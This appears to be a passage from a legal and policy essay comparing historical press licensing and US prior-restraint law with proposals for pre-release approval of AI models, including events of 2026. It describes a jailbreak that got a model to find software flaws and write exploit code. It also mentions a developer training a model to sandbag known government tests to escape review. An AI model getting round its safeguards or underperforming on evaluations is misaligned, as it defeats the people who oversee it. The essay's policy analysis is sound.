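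An official reviewing AI models would face much the same imbalance. There would be an inquiry if a model he cleared helped to cause a disaster, but nobody could name the patients harmed if he refused one that would have sped up medical research. However, a frontier developer has far more money and political influence than Brooke had, so Emerson's picture of scattered, weak defenders of publication does not fit it. Pressure from developers could make the authority too lenient.

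Delay is a simpler objection. A pamphlet about an election is useless after the vote, and Emerson points out that a film's backers lose money while it waits. This objection applies fully to AI, because developers replace frontier models within months and a long review could use up much of a model's commercial life. A legal deadline would limit the damage if models were approved automatically when the authority missed it. But it would also release models that the authority had run out of time to test.

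Licensers tend to work out of sight, as the Lord Chamberlain's staff did when they negotiated cuts with theatre managers. Emerson thinks that a trial exposes the government's reasons to public criticism, and that quiet refusals hide discrimination and other abuse. Decisions about a few famous AI models would be hard to keep quiet, but the evidence behind them might have to stay partly secret, since a full account of how a model helped testers attack a power station would be useful to an attacker. Outsiders would know that the authority had refused a model but be unable to check why. Courts hearing a liability claim after an attack would have a similar problem with the same evidence.

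A criminal defendant has the presumption of innocence, strict rules of evidence and a jury. An applicant for a licence usually has none of these, and Emerson thinks a minor official is a poor substitute. This advantage of trials over licensing was smaller in Blackstone's England, because until 1792 judges kept juries from deciding whether a text was libellous. The advantage is weaker still for AI. Juries protected writers from ministers who wanted to punish criticism, but they have no special ability to estimate whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A right to appeal licensing decisions to an independent court would also provide some of the same protection. If officials began refusing to license models because of political views in their output, the old argument for a jury would apply again.

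Emerson discusses two further differences between licensing and punishment after publication, and both look different when applied to AI. Under licensing, people know in advance what they may safely do, which is why theatre managers liked it. He thinks this benefit is not worth the harm, because licensing favours the timid over bolder people who would have taken the risk. That is a good answer for opinions, where society gains from bold speakers, but a poor one when the risk would fall on strangers. Licensing is also easier to enforce, because a missing licence is simple to prove. Emerson counts this against it, because he starts from the principle that expression should be free except in the most urgent circumstances. For an AI model that can do serious damage, easy enforcement would be an advantage.

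Blasi's point about judging in the abstract is the hardest to assess. Before publication, an official can only imagine how readers will respond, and people tend to imagine the worst. After publication, a court can look at what happened. English libel law made little use of this advantage because it judged words by their tendency to cause harm. A civil court hearing a claim about AI would make full use of it because the claimant has to prove actual damage.

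Even an authority that runs experiments on a model cannot foresee everything that millions of users will try, so for everyday harms Blasi's argument is a good reason to release the model and learn from what follows. Jeffries noticed an exception: when someone reveals a military secret, nearly all the harm comes from the first publication, and a later penalty cannot protect the secret. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be similar, since nobody can recall the copies. A court could eventually decide the case on much better evidence than any official had beforehand, but some of that evidence would exist only because the harm had already happened.

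## When do courts allow a publication to be stopped in advance?

The US First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", but it does not mention licensers or trials. American judges accepted Madison's objection that a free press also needs some protection from punishment, but they kept Blackstone's rule against previous restraints as the core of press freedom. The most important exceptions they made to that rule concern publications that could cause harm no later penalty could repair. Some of the hardest American cases about prior restraint have involved military secrets.

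### The newspaper Minnesota shut down

In 1925 Minnesota passed a law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Two years later Jay Near and Howard Guilford started the *Saturday Press* in Minneapolis. In nine issues they claimed that a Jewish gangster ran the city's gambling and bootlegging, and that the police chief was involved in graft. The paper was crudely antisemitic. Gangsters shot Guilford after the first issue.

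The paper had accused the county attorney of knowing about the rackets and doing too little, and he asked a court to close it. The judge banned further issues before any trial, and then permanently forbade the publishers to produce a scandalous or defamatory newspaper under any name. If they disobeyed, they could be jailed for a year. The state did not have to prove that anything in the paper was false. Near could have defended himself only by proving that his charges were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

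Minnesota's highest court upheld the law. It reasoned that libel prosecutions did not bring about "efficient repression" of scandal because the victims seldom went to court. In the 1690s, defenders of licensing had made much the same complaint about punishment after publication.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes quoted Blackstone's definition at length and added Madison's point that Americans needed protection from their legislatures as well as from the executive. The law differed from the old licensing because nobody had read the *Saturday Press* before it went on sale. But Near would now have had to satisfy a judge about anything new he wrote on official misconduct, and Hughes called that "of the essence of censorship". Officials who felt wronged could sue for libel, like anyone else.

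Hughes also wrote that the rule had limits. A government could stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops" in wartime, and could restrain obscenity and incitement to violence. None of these exceptions applied to Near, so Hughes's list was a comment and not part of the ruling. Still, the troopship example differs from the seditious pamphlets that England's licensers had feared, because an enemy can use a sailing date to attack a ship without being persuaded of anything, and a reply printed the next day would come too late to prevent the attack.

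### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a classified Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the *Washington Post* followed. The government asked the courts to stop both papers. Temporary orders held up publication for more than a week while the case went to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 26 June and decided it on 30 June.

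The papers won *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) by six votes to three. In an unsigned opinion of a few sentences, the U.S. Supreme Court said that any prior restraint comes to court under "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and that the government had not overcome it. Each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion. Hugo Black thought that courts could never forbid the publication of news, and that even the temporary orders had been a "flagrant" violation of the First Amendment. William Douglas stressed that Congress had never authorised such an order, and during the First World War had rejected a proposal to let the president ban the publication of defence information. He had looked through the disputed documents and found that they were "all history", with nothing later than 1968.

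In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, set out what lawyers now usually treat as the test. He agreed with the government that publishing some of the documents would do harm, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher attribute this sentence to the Court as a whole, but only Stewart and White signed it. Their votes were needed for the majority.

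Under Stewart's strict test, even a strong chance of serious damage is not enough, because the damage has to be certain. Harm that depends on a long chain of other people's decisions probably doesn't meet the test either, because it isn't direct. White added that the newspapers might still face criminal charges, and that he could uphold a conviction on facts that would not justify an injunction. As in Blackstone's time two centuries earlier, an editor could be free to publish an article and then be imprisoned for publishing it.

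### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a small left-wing magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland had worked from public sources and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons served mainly to prevent debate. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block the article, and Judge Robert Warren forbade publication.

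Warren reasoned that the Pentagon Papers decision did not settle the matter, because the newspapers of 1971 had been printing history, whereas this article described how a weapon worked. This time the government could also rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had allowed it to seek an injunction against the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. Under the Act such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Warren compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, the exception that Hughes had described, and thought that it met Stewart's test.

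It is doubtful that it did. Warren accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, and that only a government with large resources could use it. He thought it might help such a government build one sooner, which falls far short of damage that will "surely" and immediately follow. He seems to have decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe a cherished right, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which, as he saw it, nobody would have any free speech left to protect. In effect, he multiplied a small probability by an enormous harm, as do people who argue that AI should need approval before release.

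The government dropped the case that September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. *The Progressive* then published its article. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court has directly addressed the born-secret rule, and they conclude that there is no clear precedent for restraining a publication because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

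The 1979 injunction against Morland's article bound one magazine for about six months, while anyone with patience and a good library could look for the same facts. An order against one AI developer would be just as easy to get round if a rival, perhaps in another country, were ready to release the weights of a similar model. But no amateur can train a frontier model the way an amateur could research Morland's article, so an order covering the few companies able to build one might delay publication for much longer than the 1979 injunction did.

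Morland later complained in the *Cardozo Law Review* that the born-secret rule had exempted from the First Amendment the only public policy that ever risked the nation's survival. Secrecy about dangerous AI capabilities would similarly leave voters to judge a policy without much of the evidence for it.

### What a licensing scheme must include

All three of these cases concerned a court order against particular publishers. Licensing reaches everyone, and the leading American case on it is about a cinema. Maryland required exhibitors to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so, and a court convicted him, although the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It did not forbid film licensing altogether, but it required safeguards:

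- The censor has to prove that the law may suppress the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is harmless.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- The court must then decide promptly, and any restraint in the meantime may do no more than preserve the status quo.

These rules answer several of the objections to licensing that Emerson had listed ten years earlier. Under *Freedman*, an official can no longer stop a work by doing nothing, as a licenser could in 1690. Maryland's law had left the exhibitor to start any lawsuit and set no deadline for the judges, so a small cinema had little reason to go to court over one film.

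Later decisions added that a licensing law needs clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. The Supreme Court has also relaxed the rules where officials do not judge content. In 2002 it held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without *Freedman*'s procedures, because the city was managing the use of space regardless of what anyone said there. An AI agency might resemble either the film board or the parks department, and the comparison a court accepts could determine whether the agency must follow *Freedman*'s procedures.

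### Are AI models speech?

If an AI model is not speech, this law does not protect it directly. The dispute covers both a model's output and its weights, and a court could protect what the model writes without protecting the weights that produce it.

The argument for protecting weights goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption as a weapon, so he needed the State Department's permission to publish the program or even his paper about it, and the department refused. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Other courts have followed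 its logic, but programmers have not always won. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Rozenshtein thinks people misremember *Bernstein* as establishing that "code is speech". In his reading, the court held only that something can be speech even though it is code. Model weights are billions of numbers that no engineer can read, so to find out what they do, someone has to run the model or analyse it with other software. But if conveying information about itself made a thing speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein illustrates this with examples from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, and that the best way to explain a padlock may be to hand it to someone.

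Rozenshtein concedes that a government could not ban the sale of a video game by calling it machine code, and that a ban on weights might similarly infringe the rights of people who want to use the model. But most users reach models through a company's servers and never need the weights. He also accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

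The lawyer Michel Paradis argues the opposite in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He points out that a language model is made from speech that its developers choose with care. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court said that a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so the weights carry a point of view. In his view, the fact that nobody can read the weights does little to show that they aren't expression, because nobody can read the marks on a CD either.

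The CD comparison is useful but limited, because a CD player recovers the particular song a musician recorded, while running a model produces sentences that no one chose. Paradis admits that models abstract from their sources far more than a CD does, but argues that protection doesn't depend on this under existing doctrine. He may be right about the doctrine, but a law against releasing a model that can break into hospital networks has nothing to do with whether the model sounds like Fox News. A court could accept that a model contains a point of view and still uphold the law, as happened with the DVD program.

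The law professor Peter Salib makes the fullest case against protecting AI outputs in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's answer is not the speech of anyone who has speech rights. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer did not write the answer, could not have predicted it and may disagree with it, so it is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. It is not the user's speech either, because the user asked in order to hear something new. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, neither is the company. Salib accepts that the First Amendment still has some role, because people have an interest in listening and use models as tools for their own writing, but he says courts protect listening and tools less strongly than speech itself.

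Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) reaches a much stronger conclusion by starting from the listener. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas and judge them for themselves, whatever the source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse to discuss. A 1965 Supreme Court decision gives this argument some support. It protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. The decision makes it hard to argue that speech gets no protection when the speaker has none, but it does not show that instructions for making a pathogen deserve as much protection as a political tract.

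Mark and Scher take an intermediate position. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, but not model weights. They also expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model, as an amplified form of that person's speech.

Judges have so far given only partial answers. In May 2025 the federal judge in the lawsuit over the boy's suicide declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The ruling shows that liability for AI also raises free-speech questions. Because the claim was for damages, the judge did not decide whether a government may stop a release.

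### Could the United States license AI models?

If a court finds that an approval rule burdens speech, the way it classifies the rule determines what the government must show to defend it. The categories overlap, since a licensing scheme may need both safeguards and a good enough reason.

| How a court classifies the rule | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| An order forbidding a particular publication | Stewart's test: sure, direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
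| A licensing scheme for speech | Clear standards and the *Freedman* safeguards |
| A rule aimed at the content of speech | Strict scrutiny: a compelling interest, and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it |
| A rule aimed at function, or at time, place and manner | Intermediate scrutiny: an important interest, and a rule not much broader than it needs to be |

Mark and Scher apply these categories to two policies. One would classify dangerous AI research as secret, much like the born-secret rule. This would be a classic prior restraint on scientists, and the government would need hard evidence of the kind it had about nuclear weapons. The other would require approval before a model is released, and they are more hopeful about it. They argue that safety testers look for dangerous conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and don't judge a model's opinions. They contrast this with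 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

Mark and Scher acknowledge that a court could still decide that the rule targets content, because testers judge a model largely by reading what it writes. A developer might also have to retrain a model to pass, and retraining can alter how the model behaves on unrelated subjects, including politics. If a court did find that the rule targets content, strict scrutiny would apply. Mark and Scher think a careful rule could survive it, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training listed terrorist groups even in peaceful methods of settling disputes. The government did not have to show that either group in the case was about to attack the United States, so a future danger could justify the ban.

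*Holder* supports their argument less than they suggest. The law in that case covered help given to, or coordinated with, particular organisations, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently in favour of those groups. A developer who publishes weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, even if one downloads them. *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, may be more useful to a regulator. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about the videos, and it upheld the law unanimously. The justices accepted Congress's prediction that China could misuse the data without requiring proof that it had. An AI law aimed at hacking ability could be defended similarly, although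 it would deal with what the software produces, which the TikTok ruling avoided.

Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who oppose strong protection for AI developers, applied their view to California's SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024). The bill, which the governor vetoed later that year, would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions against misuse. They thought it should pass intermediate scrutiny, even if it kept some models off the market for years. They compared it to a ban on fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. But they would have expected a court to object if officials rejected every certificate without reading it, or set a standard that they knew no one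 could meet.

Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to such a law because it singled out models by the computing power used to train them. This is probably the most practical difference between the two sides. An agency needs some way to decide which models to examine, and computing power is easy to measure. But a limit based on computing power also covers large models that are harmless, so a court applying strict scrutiny could reject it as too broad. Paradis does not think strict scrutiny always defeats a law concerned with national security, and he would let governments forbid AI systems to give instructions for making illegal drugs. His view could therefore allow a narrow rule about dangerous abilities.

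*Freedman*'s rule on the burden of proof is a bigger obstacle than Mark and Scher admit. They list it among the safeguards that a licensing scheme must have, yet the approval system they describe requires the developer to demonstrate safety. If models count as speech and the agency judges their content, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous. An approval agency modelled on drug regulation puts the burden on the developer instead, and its supporters regard that as its main attraction.

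The agency would also need a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied a doctrine that requires an agency to point to clear authority from Congress when it decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no such authority over AI models in existing law. A clear statute would also help with the First Amendment, since Douglas in 1971 and Warren in 1979 both gave weight to what Congress had or hadn't authorised. Even with a statute, the agency would need time to write its rules. Mark and Scher say that White House review can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review up to 90 more, for a total of seven or eight months. They think this is too slow for AI and want Congress to exempt the agency from some of these steps. They also want the agency to revise its standards often, which would make the standards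 harder for developers to follow.

Thorlin (2026) sees less room for regulation, arguing in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

### Safeguards whether or not weights are speech

Vagle argued in October 2026 that it is unclear whether model weights are speech. He proposed that legislators include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, without waiting for that question to be settled.

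There is a good practical reason for Congress to include these safeguards before courts decide whether weights are speech. If Congress creates an agency without them and a court decides three years later that weights are speech, the system could collapse just when a dangerous model is awaiting a decision. If Congress includes them and a court decides that weights are not speech, the agency will have lost some speed and convenience, but developers will have gained protection from officials who want to punish a company for its politics, which they would want whatever the Constitution required.

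Clear standards are the easiest of the safeguards to provide. Congress could name the abilities that justify refusal, and the agency could publish the tests and the results that count as failure, withholding details that would help an attacker. The current federal arrangement falls well short of this. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration has not released its framework and that it is unclear which models it covers. The standards should also not cover a model's opinions. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that rules about the documents in which developers set out their models' values raise First Amendment problems, even though those documents may be the most effective way to influence how models behave.

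The burden of proof would have more serious drawbacks. When experts cannot say how likely a disaster is, whoever has to prove the point will often lose. If that is the government, some dangerous models will be released. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to hand over its test results while the government still has to persuade the judge. The developer holds most of the evidence, so this division is fairly natural. But compulsory disclosure has its own constitutional difficulties. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, think that state laws requiring AI companies to reveal information may conflict with the First Amendment, with California as an early test.

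Speed is the other difficulty. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing a frontier model properly may take weeks, and the judge would depend on experts to explain the results. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint to preserve the status quo, but its usefulness depends on how the model is released. If the developer offers only hosted access, the agency could let the release go ahead while the court considers the case, because the developer can withdraw the model if it loses. The agency has to hold a release of the weights until the court has decided, since winning later would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

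## Do governments now approve AI models before release?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 a government order led one American developer to shut off its two newest models, and a government request led another to delay a release. The White House has since completed a review procedure and kept it secret.

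China comes closer to press licensing. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required any service offered to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, and officials treat registration as a condition of launch. The rules also require output to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese officials, like England's licensers, judge opinions as well as dangers.

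### Proposals for an approval system

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model already in use, and copies can spread quickly. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report on their models, and enforce the standards. They considered licensing as one of several ways to enforce them.

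Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval system for the largest AI projects, modelled on how American agencies clear drugs and aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a large training run. After training, experiments on the model would have to show it was safe, and the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow deployment. Monitoring would continue after release. The permission to train comes at an earlier stage than book licensing did, since nobody in 1690 needed a licence to write a manuscript.

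Salvador expected five main difficulties. Developers might deploy a model without permission, and the regulator would have to define what makes a model ready, find experiments that give reliable answers, exempt safe models early on, and limit paperwork. The American government adopted neither of Salvador's approval stages in 2026, but it soon had to decide what an experiment on a model had proved.

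### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that announcement began the process that led to President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the order in full. Trump's stated reason was that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new national security concerns. He gave officials 60 days to design a review with these parts:

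- Agencies would develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer could ask whether a model it was building would qualify.
- It could then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
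- The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

Earlier drafts of the order set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under the signed order, officials may examine a model for up to 30 days before its first release to partners, but they have no power to approve or refuse a release.

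Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the order isn't a prior restraint on its own terms. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misclassified a model could not sue under it. Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is punishment after the act, and it applies to the intruder rather than the developer.

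Some observers thought a voluntary review was too weak. Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but told Roll Call (2026) that he would "go farther" and pass his bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal to make such reporting and monitoring mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition covered too few models, or the review was too short to find the risks.

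Others thought the programme was already close to a licensing system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, pointed out that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but creates the test such an agency would need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) went further, calling the programme involuntary preapproval in practice. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and by the end of June could cite two examples.

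### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

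The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

Anthropic replied that this proved very little. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. It distinguished a narrow "jailbreak", which gets a model to do one thing its safeguards should block, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, and Anthropic thought that recalling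 models over narrow ones would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

The government never published its side, so outsiders have only the account of a company with a lot of revenue at stake. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon demonstration was harmless in itself. They are weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked in a model with Fable's abilities, although Anthropic reported that the method exposed none of the model's unusual abilities. An official who had known about the method for only a few days might reasonably have wanted more time. That would justify a short suspension with stated reasons, but Anthropic did not receive one.

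On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers could use it again the next day, nineteen days after the letter. Fortune also reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the intervening work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

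Anthropic had meanwhile trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give designated officials access to the safeguards and expanded early access to models that surpassed existing ones in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to notify them of serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for government tests. Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

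#### What kind of restraint was it?

Fable was already on sale when the stop order came, but American law might still treat the order as a prior restraint on everything that users would have asked the model afterwards. The Supreme Court treated the 1971 order against the *New York Times* as a prior restraint even though the paper had already published the first instalments of the Pentagon Papers. Anthropic would first have to persuade a court that a model, or what it writes, is speech.

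The government has not disclosed the legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips to particular buyers, but never one that barred all foreigners from a product. It is also unclear how finding ordinary software flaws relates to weapons of mass destruction.

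If Just Security is right, Anthropic was subject to a licensing requirement ten days after Trump disclaimed one. The two orders were still legally compatible, because Section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have. Any developer who took the disclaimer as a promise that no agency would require a license was mistaken.

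A court challenge would have been difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual procedure for reviewing agency actions. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, as Daniel Bernstein did when he challenged the export rules on encryption in the 1990s. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

The shutdown worked because Anthropic ran both models on its own servers. If a government can stop a model that quickly after release, it has less reason to require approval first. This would not work for models with published weights, such as Kimi K2.7, which no American export order could have switched off.

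### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June. After it showed the government what the models could do, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI told the government who those partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. Stratfor quotes the company as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

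Formally, the government imposed no restraint, since OpenAI agreed to a request. But the request came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI could infer what might follow a refusal. The Center for American Progress calls the use of export controls an "implicit threat" to every later model. OpenAI, however, said it cooperated because doing so would help it reach general release sooner.

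American courts sometimes find that a request described as voluntary was coercive. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors, naming titles it found objectionable and mentioning its duty to recommend prosecutions. It had no power to ban a book, but distributors withdrew the titles. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated the letters as a system of informal censorship and held it unconstitutional. OpenAI could rely on that decision only if its models counted as speech, and it would have to prove that the request carried a threat.

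A twelve-day delay is long enough to matter when a rival is releasing a competing model the same month, and OpenAI could not know at the start that the delay would last only twelve days.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that they had finished, but the White House did not release the text. Conner found in October that outsiders still could not tell who had access to the framework, or whether a developer who joined could share a model with foreign governments. A British or European safety institute might therefore lose early access to American models under terms it cannot read.

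Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The group had asked in August for information about the framework, the legal authority for it and the companies taking part (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review, and an attacker could learn which methods worked. Neither reason justifies withholding a list of participating companies or a statement of legal authority. England's printers might not have known what a licenser would find "offensive", but they could at least read the Act that gave him the power to decide.

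According to Allen, the framework covers models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If so, the government reviews models it could later order shut down, but not models with public code, which nobody can recall after release.

### The order and commitment of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with the heads of the leading AI companies, a voluntary agreement. The order does not restrict anyone. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The definition could matter later if Congress or an agency used it to decide which systems a rule covers.

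The agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has more substance. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what a model can do and keep it from hacking into other systems.

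The companies did not agree to wait for anyone's approval, so the commitment is neither a prior restraint nor a stop order. It has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open turning these steps into law "over time".

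Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the agreement as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The reason Trump gave was that the models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. If people misused them, he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab them". Punishing misuse after release comes close to the English arrangement after 1695, but that same year his Commerce Department had withdrawn a model from sale over a suspected flaw in its safeguards.

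Writing in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path towards an industry standard but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. An auditor's report could be useful whatever the answers, since it would give courts and legislators a record of what a company knew, though a company breaks no law by ignoring its auditor.

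### The power to block releases in the Senate talks

In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also leading Senate talks on a bill that would give the government an explicit power to stop a release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises what Reuters learned from two Senate aides and others close to the talks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, require developers to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and override state AI laws.

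The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said developers must be required to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, which would be a narrower concern than the cyber risks behind the June orders.

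A power to block a model before release would be a prior restraint in the plain sense, but not necessarily a licensing system, because a developer could release the model unless an official blocked it. The difference matters when the government is slow or understaffed, since under a licensing system the developer would have to wait for approval. The two systems become more alike if the law makes developers submit each model and wait while officials test it.

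Court review would be a large improvement on the Fable order. But in the version Reuters described, the company would have to bring the case, whereas *Freedman* requires the censor to do so. If models count as speech and the government judges their content, the Senate's version could fail in court for that reason alone.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 lets developers release general-purpose models without approval, but it places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that a model will reach it, but does not have to wait for a reply before release. The developer must also test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect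 the model from theft and report serious incidents.

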